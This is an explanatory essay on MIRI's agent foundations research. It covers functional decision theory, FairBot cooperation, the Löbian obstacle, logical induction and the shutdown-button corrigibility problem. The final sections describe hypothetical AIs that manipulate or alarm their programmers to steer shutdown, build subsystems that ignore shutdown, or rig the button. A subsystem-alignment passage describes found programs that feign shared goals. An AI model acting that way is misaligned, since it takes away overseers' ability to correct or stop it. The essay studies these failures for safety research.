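Deterrence depends on each side predicting the other. People predict one another badly, but anyone who has an AI's code and weights can run a copy and watch what it does. MIRI's researchers thought the standard theories of rational choice go wrong for agents that can be predicted this way, and they spent years looking for a better theory.

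Decision theory is the study of which choice is best for an agent, given what it believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explained in *Functional Decision Theory* that it matters for AI because programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict, so AI systems should frequently encounter copies or good predictors of themselves. Programmers may also decide how to treat a system by predicting its behaviour, and its later choice is then tied to a decision they have already made.

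The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. Two people in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. A player may think that, whatever her twin does, she gains $1,000 by defecting. Her twin then thinks the same, so both defect and leave with $1,000. No human has such a twin, but two copies of a program could easily end up in this game.

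### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1969. A transparent box, A, contains $1,000, and an opaque box, B, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only box B or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take only box B, and she has since gone away.

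*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only box B would be good evidence that the predictor had filled it, and taking both would be good evidence that she had not. The expected values are:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

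An EDT agent therefore takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the best effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the chance that the box is full, the agent works out these values instead:

- Box B alone: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she nearly always leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

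The usual defence of CDT is that this predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a puzzle can be unfair in that way. For example, somebody could pay only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and this would not make choosing alphabetically rational. But Newcomb's predictor pays everyone she expects to take one box, however they reach that decision.

CDT agents would also pay, before the predictor made her prediction, to bind themselves to taking one box. If they could rewrite their own code, they would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. This makes CDT an awkward theory for self-improving machines, because MIRI's early plans relied on such machines to keep their design intact.

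### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT), the alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 though neither affects the other. If one calculator's answer were different, the other's would be too, because they compute the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link *subjunctive dependence*. A coincidental similarity, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't create this link, because repainting one would reveal nothing about the other.

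In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect already computed the agent's decision function. An FDT agent therefore asks what would happen if that function produced "one box" and what would happen if it produced "both boxes". The prediction changes along with the action, so she calculates the same expected payoffs, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and takes one box. She refuses to imagine her decision changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same, but she does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

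The three theories differ in the quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible:

- EDT: E(V | act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(my function's output = a))

Here V is the payoff, E means expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". The *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting something directly and then changing only what depends on it. In CDT the agent sets her physical action, and in FDT she sets the output of her decision function, wherever that function is run or predicted.

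### Cases where the older theories lose

EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about "XOR blackmail". In this case, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains this rule.

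An EDT agent pays, because given the letter, paying would mean that her house is sound and refusing would mean that it is infested. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Suppose one house in a hundred has them. A woman who would pay gets the letter in the other 99 cases and loses $1,000 each time, in addition to the damage when she does have termites, so her average loss is $10,990. If she would refuse, she gets the letter only when she has termites, and her average loss is $10,000. Anyone who knows that an agent follows EDT can therefore take money from it by arranging for it to receive good news.

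An FDT agent refuses, because the letter's arrival depends on her decision function but whether she has termites does not. A CDT agent also refuses, so this case alone gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, used an old story to argue against CDT. Death meets a man in Damascus and says that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or pay to flee to Aleppo, but Death has already decided where to go, based on a perfect prediction of where the man will be. If a CDT agent expects to stay, he concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that he should flee. Once he expects to flee, he concludes that he should stay. On one version of CDT, he deliberates until the two options look equally good. If he values his life at $1,000 and the journey costs $1, *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives his final confidence that he will stay as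 50.05 per cent, so nearly half the time he pays to flee and dies anyway.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent values his life at $1,000,000 and can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so using it would give him an even chance of survival. A CDT agent turns it down. He treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he acts as if he had at least an even chance without the coin, even though he knows that Death will find him. This is probably the most damaging example for CDT, since it doesn't depend on intuitions about leaving money in a box. Even so, many defenders of CDT deny that their theory gets such cases wrong.

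Agents that follow either of the older theories, CDT or EDT, do badly in a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent knows it will have nothing to gain by paying once it reaches the city, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves. An FDT agent would pay, so it usually gets the ride.

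| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Termite letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Desert driver, after arrival | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays |

### Timeless and updateless decision theory

FDT had two forerunners. In *timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky wrote up in 2010, an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of the abstract computation it carries out. In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a policy, meaning a plan for every observation it might make, and keeps to that policy whatever it sees.

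The difference this makes is clearest when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing that it is full. Under CDT or EDT, an agent who sees the million would take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. An updateless agent would take only box B, because agents with that policy almost always find it full and agents who would take both almost never do. An FDT agent does the same.

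Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agent foundations research, later described FDT as an umbrella term for this family of theories and said some of its vagueness was deliberate. He considered updateless decision theory the more concrete version. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses policies, but they used single actions in most of their paper for simplicity.

### Programs that read each other's code

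Exact copies have an obvious reason to cooperate. Two different programs can also cooperate if each can read the other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. He called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

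A simple example is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, which doesn't change what the program does, the programs no longer match and both defect.

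*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, describes programs that use mathematical proof instead of matching text. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each needs to know what the other will do first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the logic that gets them out:

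1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The formal system in which FairBot searches can itself prove that step.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

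The proof depends on how the programs behave, so a stray comment no longer matters. If the formal system proves only truths, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects gets mutual defection, which is worse for that player than mutual cooperation. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would do better by defecting.

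The result shows that selfish programs can keep an agreement without a court, a reputation or a second meeting, but it assumes that each can prove facts about the other's behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for short programs. Nobody can prove such facts about a large neural network, so the result gives little reason to expect today's AI systems to cooperate in this way.

### Whether a rational agent would accept a known loss

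Academic philosophers have mostly been unpersuaded by FDT. When Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal, Schwarz refereed it and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. However, the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's paper in 2020.

Schwarz, who works on decision theory, finds some of FDT's recommendations "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent may refuse to pay, because a blackmailer who predicts well seldom threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that you are already facing the threat, so you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

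FDT does not always advise refusing blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If e is the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore favours refusal only if e is below 0.1 per cent. With Schwarz's price of $1 and the same damage, e would have to be below one in a million, so an FDT agent would probably pay the dollar to an ordinary human blackmailer.

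William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you, predicted that you would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody else can learn from your choice. MacAskill says that under FDT you should take the left box. He thinks any acceptable theory must meet a condition he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that when you are certain of each option's outcome, you should choose the option with the best one.

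Demski replied in the comments that the choice looks different when considered before the predictor acts. People who would take the left box almost always find it harmless and pay nothing, while those who would take the right box almost always pay $100. On these figures, taking the left box is the better policy unless you would pay more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars to avoid the fire. Demski compared the victim to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

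MacAskill also worried that judging by one's earlier beliefs would mean ignoring what one has learned since. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but learns from tasting them that she prefers hummus, should eat the hummus. Demski agreed, and explained that an updateless agent would eat it too, because the best policy from the start is to eat whichever she turns out to like. The theories disagree only when somebody else has acted on a prediction of the policy.

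Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, thought a version of MacAskill's objection succeeds for humans. If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person could reason that taking the left box won't hurt him if he is the simulation but will burn him if he is real, so he should take the right box. Updateless decision theory can't express that kind of selfishness, because it requires an agent to care about its copies too. Dai did not think this mattered much for AI, since there seems to be no reason to build one with selfish values.

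His distinction seems right. The builder of an AI chooses its policy before anyone has predicted it, so the builder wants the policy with the best expected outcome at that point. A person already facing the bomb is choosing after the prediction has been made, and FDT's supporters have not shown that she must choose as a builder would.

Schwarz also objects that builders could keep CDT and change what the agent wants. If the twins in the prisoner's dilemma cared about each other's payoffs as much as their own, each would cooperate under CDT. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved these problems similarly in humans. Changing the agent's desires would not help in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in the real world. They could become more common once people can copy and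 simulate the agents they deal with.

### Whether two processes run the same function

An FDT agent has to know which events depend on its own decision function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign calculator computes a different function if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function in different notation if the sign means the opposite there. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct. If so, nothing determines whether Newcomb's predictor ran the agent's algorithm either, and FDT gives no definite advice.

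He adds that most successful predictors wouldn't run anyone's algorithm. A predictor might only ask where people come from, for example, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then seem to treat the link between the prediction and the choice as a coincidence and recommend taking both boxes, even though people wanted the theory because it recommended taking one.

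Demski accepted some of this. He wrote that it is not obvious that anyone should take one box when the predictor looks only at nationality, since changing one's own decision might barely affect the national pattern. On the calculators, he thought that anyone who explains minds as computations needs some fact about which computation a brain is performing, if only to say whether an animal is suffering. Others therefore share the difficulty, but it remains a problem for FDT, because an FDT agent needs an answer before it can choose, whereas a philosopher can do other work without settling the nature of computation.

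### Reasoning about false mathematics

A function has only one output for a given input. If an agent's decision function produces "one box", saying it produces "both boxes" is as false as saying 6288 + 1048 is 3159. An FDT agent still has to work out what would follow if such false statements were true. Philosophers and MIRI's researchers call these hypotheticals *logical counterfactuals*.

Schwarz points out that in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT's output were different from what it is, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He does not see why the agent must imagine false mathematics. She could suppose only that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is possible.

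Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians can reason sensibly about conjectures without knowing which are false. But this comparison covers only part of the problem, because a mathematician can explore both possibilities while the answer is unknown, whereas an agent must still imagine deciding otherwise after it has worked out its own decision.

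Demski agreed that the difficulty is grave and said it would seem damning if another approach could avoid it, but he did not believe any could. A causal theorist, too, has to ask what would happen if a machine acted differently. If the machine can prove what its own program will do, that question may also require supposing that a false mathematical statement is true. Demski could point to simplified models in which an agent treats an action as possible in a sense drawn from provability logic, but none comes close to an agent that works in the real world.

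### Whether FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it get more of what they want. They exclude "unfair" problems, in which somebody punishes agents for the theory they follow and not for what they do, but they could not define fairness precisely. For example, somebody might punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of the FDT agent. The punishment then depends only on what agents do, but the FDT agent always receives it.

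Schwarz and MacAskill both reply that the answer depends on what one measures. A CDT agent who already faces the blackmailer or the bomb does better than an FDT agent in the same situation. Over a lifetime, though, people who threaten only easy targets may leave the FDT agent alone. MacAskill would assess acts and characters separately. He says that defecting against a stranger can be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates.

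Schwarz also described a case where FDT agents seem to do worse even on average. A man knows that having children will make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. Under FDT he should have children, because if FDT's output were "don't", his father would probably not have had him. One reader objected that the story fails when applied to every earlier generation, since some ancestor must have made the choice without this reason. Schwarz answered that he had meant a case where the father's choice is only probably the same, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that case.

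Demski's best argument is that CDT and EDT agents would often switch to FDT before facing these problems, if they could, while an FDT agent would keep its own theory. This matters a great deal if the agent can edit its own code, though it doesn't show that FDT is correct.

### What MIRI wanted from the theory

MIRI called FDT its "proposal for a general-purpose decision theory" in *New paper* (2017), a blog post announcing an early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. That same year, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that people would need to formalise practical alternatives to CDT and EDT if they wanted AI systems to avoid the odd behaviour in these puzzles. A reader could easily conclude that MIRI meant to program FDT into an AI.

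MIRI's staff have said that their purpose was instead to become less confused about what good reasoning is, and that they did not expect anyone to code the theory directly into a machine. The 2017 paper is at least consistent with this. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could solve their equations for a realistic agent, because it would have to consider every possible action and everything it believes. They studied ideal agents because they expected limited ones to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

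This partly answers MacAskill, who said that the best procedure to code into an AI would be far messier than any of the three theories. It does not resolve his complaint about calculators, because FDT still relies on an unclear idea of "the same function". FDT is more convincing as a demonstration that CDT and EDT fail for predictable agents than as a finished replacement for them.

Pearl's methods let scientists work out causes from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for finding which facts depend on a piece of mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares thought this was perhaps the largest open problem in their theory, FDT. Updateless decision theory is clear for a single agent who knows all the relevant mathematics, but according to Demski it does not yet cover games with several players, or agents who are unsure of logical facts. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs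 a measure of how similar two algorithms are. Without one, an AI that meets a slightly altered copy of itself cannot tell whether the copy will choose as it does.

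## Self-trust, logical uncertainty and shutdown

Decision theory was one of six subjects on a research agenda that MIRI released in December 2014. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) began with three questions: how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to get the agent to cooperate when people correct its design. The name "agent foundations" dates from 2016 and, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), was meant to distinguish this agenda from a second one that MIRI was about to start.

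| Problem | Question | Why a safe machine needs an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? | An AI that cares only about its observations may seize control of its own sensors |
| Decision theory | What would happen if the agent did something else? | An AI with good goals could still choose badly when others predict or copy it |
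| Logical uncertainty | How sure should it be of conclusions it has not worked out yet? | An AI needs such conclusions whenever it predicts the effects of a plan |
| Vingean reflection | How can it trust a successor more intelligent than itself? | A self-improving AI is only as safe as its early versions' judgment of their own changes |
| Corrigibility | How can it allow for flaws in its own design? | Programmers will make mistakes and need to fix them |
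| Value learning | How can it learn what its operators want? | Nobody can write out human intentions in full |

"Vingean" refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they could start on immediately and that few others were studying. They left out program verification, though they considered it crucial, because many researchers already worked on it. They also wanted problems that people could not safely delegate to AI. Most AI systems would have their own reasons to improve computer vision, so people could delegate that work. But an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design a way to correct AI systems.

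Soares and Fallenstein thought testing alone would not be enough. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. A superintelligence could find far stranger shortcuts, so they wanted an exact statement of the problem a safe AI should solve, and an explanation of why a particular system would solve it. The explanation had to wait until somebody designed such a system, but they thought work on the statement could begin at once.

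### Agents inside the world they act on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later organised these problems around the difficulty that a real agent is part of the world it is trying to change. Most theories of rational choice instead treat an agent like a person playing a video game. The paper calls this player Alexei. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain. Emmy, the paper's example of a real agent, lives in a world that is too large to fit in her head and may contain copies of her. She is made of parts that can change or break like anything else.

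The best formal model of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI.

Researchers have long complained that this makes AIXI a poor model of a real machine. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to turn those complaints into theorems. It focuses on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Hutter now works at Google DeepMind, so interest in embedded agency extends beyond MIRI's circle.

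Demski and Garrabrant also discuss "subsystem alignment", a problem that the 2014 agenda did not list separately. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a process to raise money, and that process might recommend plans that raise more money but destroy the world. A subsystem with a conflicting goal can also arise by accident. Someone who searches a large enough range of possible programs for one that performs well may find a program with its own goal, and that program has a reason to look as though it shares the searcher's goal.

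They add that people currently optimise mostly by finding something they don't understand and checking whether it achieves the goal. This is the closest of MIRI's abstract problems to the book's account of how trained systems end up with goals nobody chose.

### Why a machine cannot simply trust its own proofs

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to keep its goals however many times it rewrote itself. An obvious rule is that it should change itself only after proving that the change is safe. MIRI's researchers started from this rule and found an obstacle in Löb's theorem, which is also the reason two FairBots cooperate.

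Let □P mean "the proof system can prove P". Löb's theorem applies to any proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The theorem is surprising because □P → P looks harmless. It means only that P is true if the system can prove it. The usual proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if the system can prove S, then P".

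1. Assume that the system proves □P → P.
2. If the system could prove S, it could check that proof and so prove □S as well. Since S amounts to □S → P, it could then prove P.
3. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
4. Combining this with the assumption, it proves □S → P.
5. But that is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S, and by checking the proof it also proves □S.
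6. From □S and □S → P, it proves P.

Suppose an AI wants to build a more intelligent successor that will also act only on proofs in the same system. The AI cannot check every future action in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. That guarantee is □P → P for every statement P about safety. With this guarantee, the AI could use Löb's theorem to prove that *every* action is safe, including one that would kill everybody. If it trusts the system on every subject, it can also prove that 0 = 1.

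Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. An AI that follows this rule cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, unless its proof system is inconsistent.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system. An AI can have an extra axiom stating that everything its successor's system proves is true. The successor needs a similar axiom about its own successor, and each generation has one fewer of these axioms than the last. An AI that starts with a hundred of them can approve only a hundred generations, but MIRI wanted an AI that could keep improving itself indefinitely.

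Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it will approve a successor built on the same pattern, the way identical tiles cover a floor. They proved that, in simple logical models, technical devices could avoid the obstacle by stopping the loss of strength from one generation to the next. One device replaces the fixed number of axioms with an unspecified number. The agent trusts a successor whose number is one smaller, and never knows that the number has reached zero. Their extension to probabilities was very crude, and they left open what rule a realistic self-modifying agent should follow.

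Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent about its own choices. In a puzzle that Demski and Garrabrant explain, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, takes the $5 if it proves that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because the agent does not take the $10 and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything.

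So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. With enough time to search for proofs, it always takes the $5, and more time does not help. This is the simplest form of the problem with logical counterfactuals: the agent chooses badly because of correct reasoning about an action it will not take.

### Prices for unproved mathematics

Real agents rarely have proofs of anything important, so they need probabilities. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, but not about an unfinished calculation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic just as surely as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Probability theory requires an agent to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, so an ideal reasoner would have to be certain of the digit without calculating it. The theory thus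 assumes "logical omniscience", which means that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so 30 per cent means 30 cents. A slow process proves theorems one by one, and the reasoner tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

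A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if a program can work out its trades in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines exploitation by the value of a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, over time, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A trader who risks more and more money in the hope of a big win therefore does not count as exploiting the market.

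Suppose a reasoner prices each statement of the form "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, where a share pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader could sell one share, wait until somebody calculates the digit, and then sell a share in a later one. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader collects $500 on 1,000 sales and pays out about $100. This profit of roughly $400 would keep growing with more sales, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents forever. If the price fell to 3 cents, another trader would profit by buying. If nobody has a fast way to predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

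Traders can also exploit inconsistent prices. Suppose a program will print a single number, so it cannot print both 0 and 1. If a reasoner prices a share in "it prints 0" at 70 cents and a share in "it prints 1" at 60 cents, a trader can sell it both for $1.30 and pay out at most $1. A reasoner that keeps making this kind of mistake keeps losing money, so a logical inductor eventually learns to avoid it, often long before anyone has run the programs.

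Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Roughly, it runs a growing collection of possible traders, limits what each can lose, and looks for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing. They also proved that every logical inductor has several other properties people had wanted. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It learns what its current probabilities are and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This was close to the kind of self-trust that the Löbian obstacle had ruled out for agents relying on proof.

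The algorithm's inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power on a huge number of traders, most of which use bad strategies, and it cannot choose which questions are worth working on. Most of its guarantees also apply only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that may take, so a logical inductor could still give badly wrong probabilities when someone needs an answer. This is a serious gap in a safety result, because an AI might have to judge a dangerous plan correctly the first time.

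Researchers have since tried to combine self-trust with uncertainty. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, noticed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would "tile", meaning approve successors like themselves. Demski, who had left MIRI by then, and his co-authors Hsia and Rapoport recount this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They sketch proofs that expected utility maximisers can tile if they follow certain versions of updateless decision theory.

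According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the earlier theorem shows that such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, but it assumes the agent is logically omniscient. The follow-up paper proposes replacing this assumption with a condition on a logical inductor, but its argument needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

Some computer scientists are returning to proof, including Amin, who suggests in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with every change, and that progress in verification and language models makes this worth another look. Her proposal resembles the rule MIRI began with. It can work for many properties if people use a fixed proof checker that the system may not alter. Löb's theorem becomes a problem when an AI also tries to replace the checker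 with an equally strong one, or to build a successor that judges its own proofs. A programmer can forbid both, but the kind of self-improving superintelligence MIRI had in mind would need a safe way to do them.

### The shutdown button

Even an agent that reasoned perfectly about its successors would protect whatever goal it started with. MIRI therefore looked for a goal that would lead an agent to let its programmers correct it. This property would later be very important for the task AGI. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to a toy version with a single shutdown button. They did not expect anyone to use the result in a real AI.

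They first considered two simpler remedies. One was to make the AI unsure of its goal, so that it would learn from its programmers. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, thinking they can complain if it misbehaves. It might study which drugs make people most satisfied and resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. The fault would lie in the programmers' design, because the AI would be learning exactly as they designed it to.

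Programmers could also add penalties for lying or for blocking the button. An AI that still had an incentive to mislead them would then search for tricks that the definitions of lying and blocking did not cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an AI with no incentive to look for such tricks.

In their model, the AI takes an action a<sub>1</sub>, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action a<sub>2</sub>. The utility function U<sub>N</sub> scores its normal work, and U<sub>S</sub> scores how well it shuts down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five conditions:

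1. The AI shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds only subsystems and successors that also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

The simplest combination uses U<sub>N</sub> when nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> when somebody does. It is hard to choose how many points to give for shutting down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work is worth 100 points and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The AI could reassure the programmers and lower the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them and raise it to 90 per cent, but the effort would reduce the value of its normal work to 90.

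| Points for shutting down | Do nothing | Reassure the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **83** | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

If shutting down scores too low, the AI manipulates people into not pressing the button. If it scores too high, the AI frightens them into pressing it, perhaps by doing real damage. The AI leaves people alone only when shutting down and continuing to run score about the same.

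No fixed score will keep them equal, because the value of normal work changes. An AI that wins a lottery suddenly has more to lose from shutting down. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique of Armstrong's called *utility indifference*. Their version corrects the score after each first action:

U = U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button

U = U<sub>S</sub> + f(a<sub>1</sub>) if somebody does

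f(a<sub>1</sub>) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a<sub>1</sub>]

Here E means expected value. The correction adds the value the AI would have expected from continuing to work and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The AI then expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any of its normal work to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down properly if the button is pressed, because the correction depends only on a<sub>1</sub> and cannot affect its choice of a<sub>2</sub>.

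But the AI has no reason to make anything else obey the button. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery and can save a minute by leaving out the shutdown command. U<sub>S</sub> might assign minus a million points to machinery that keeps running. The correction then adds the million back, and the AI still gains the value of the minute it saved. It would accept any amount of damage after shutdown for the slightest convenience before it, so it fails the fourth condition completely. Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but it still leads an AI to act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the requirement that the AI should want to keep its switch working even when it can rewrite itself.

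The AI also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which leads to a stranger failure. Suppose U<sub>N</sub> gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. An AI that just watches the coin expects 5 points. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If nobody presses the button, the coin must then have landed heads, so the expected value of U<sub>N</sub> given no press is 10. The correction gives the AI the same 10 points if the arm presses the button. The AI therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

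An AI that cannot reach its own button could get the same result by planning to do something destructive after every disappointment, so that people shut it down. It might also try to change people who would shut it down after news it considers good. Soares and colleagues noticed that this resembles evidential decision theory, in which an agent can give something up to get good news that it does not cause. They thought a better account of counterfactuals might solve this part of the problem. The machinery problem looked harder to them, because indifference seemed to depend on compensating the AI for whatever it loses by being shut down.

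They could not even say exactly how they wanted the AI to behave. An AI that put protecting its shutdown command above everything else might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that the command still worked. It is also unclear what shutting down should involve for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its cranes at once may hurt someone, but taking the building apart first would require part of the AI to keep running for days.

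Later researchers have confirmed that indifference removes an AI's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but an indifferent AI may not maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down. Other researchers have worked out Armstrong's methods in much more detail, and some of them think the 2015 failure made corrigibility seem harder than it is.

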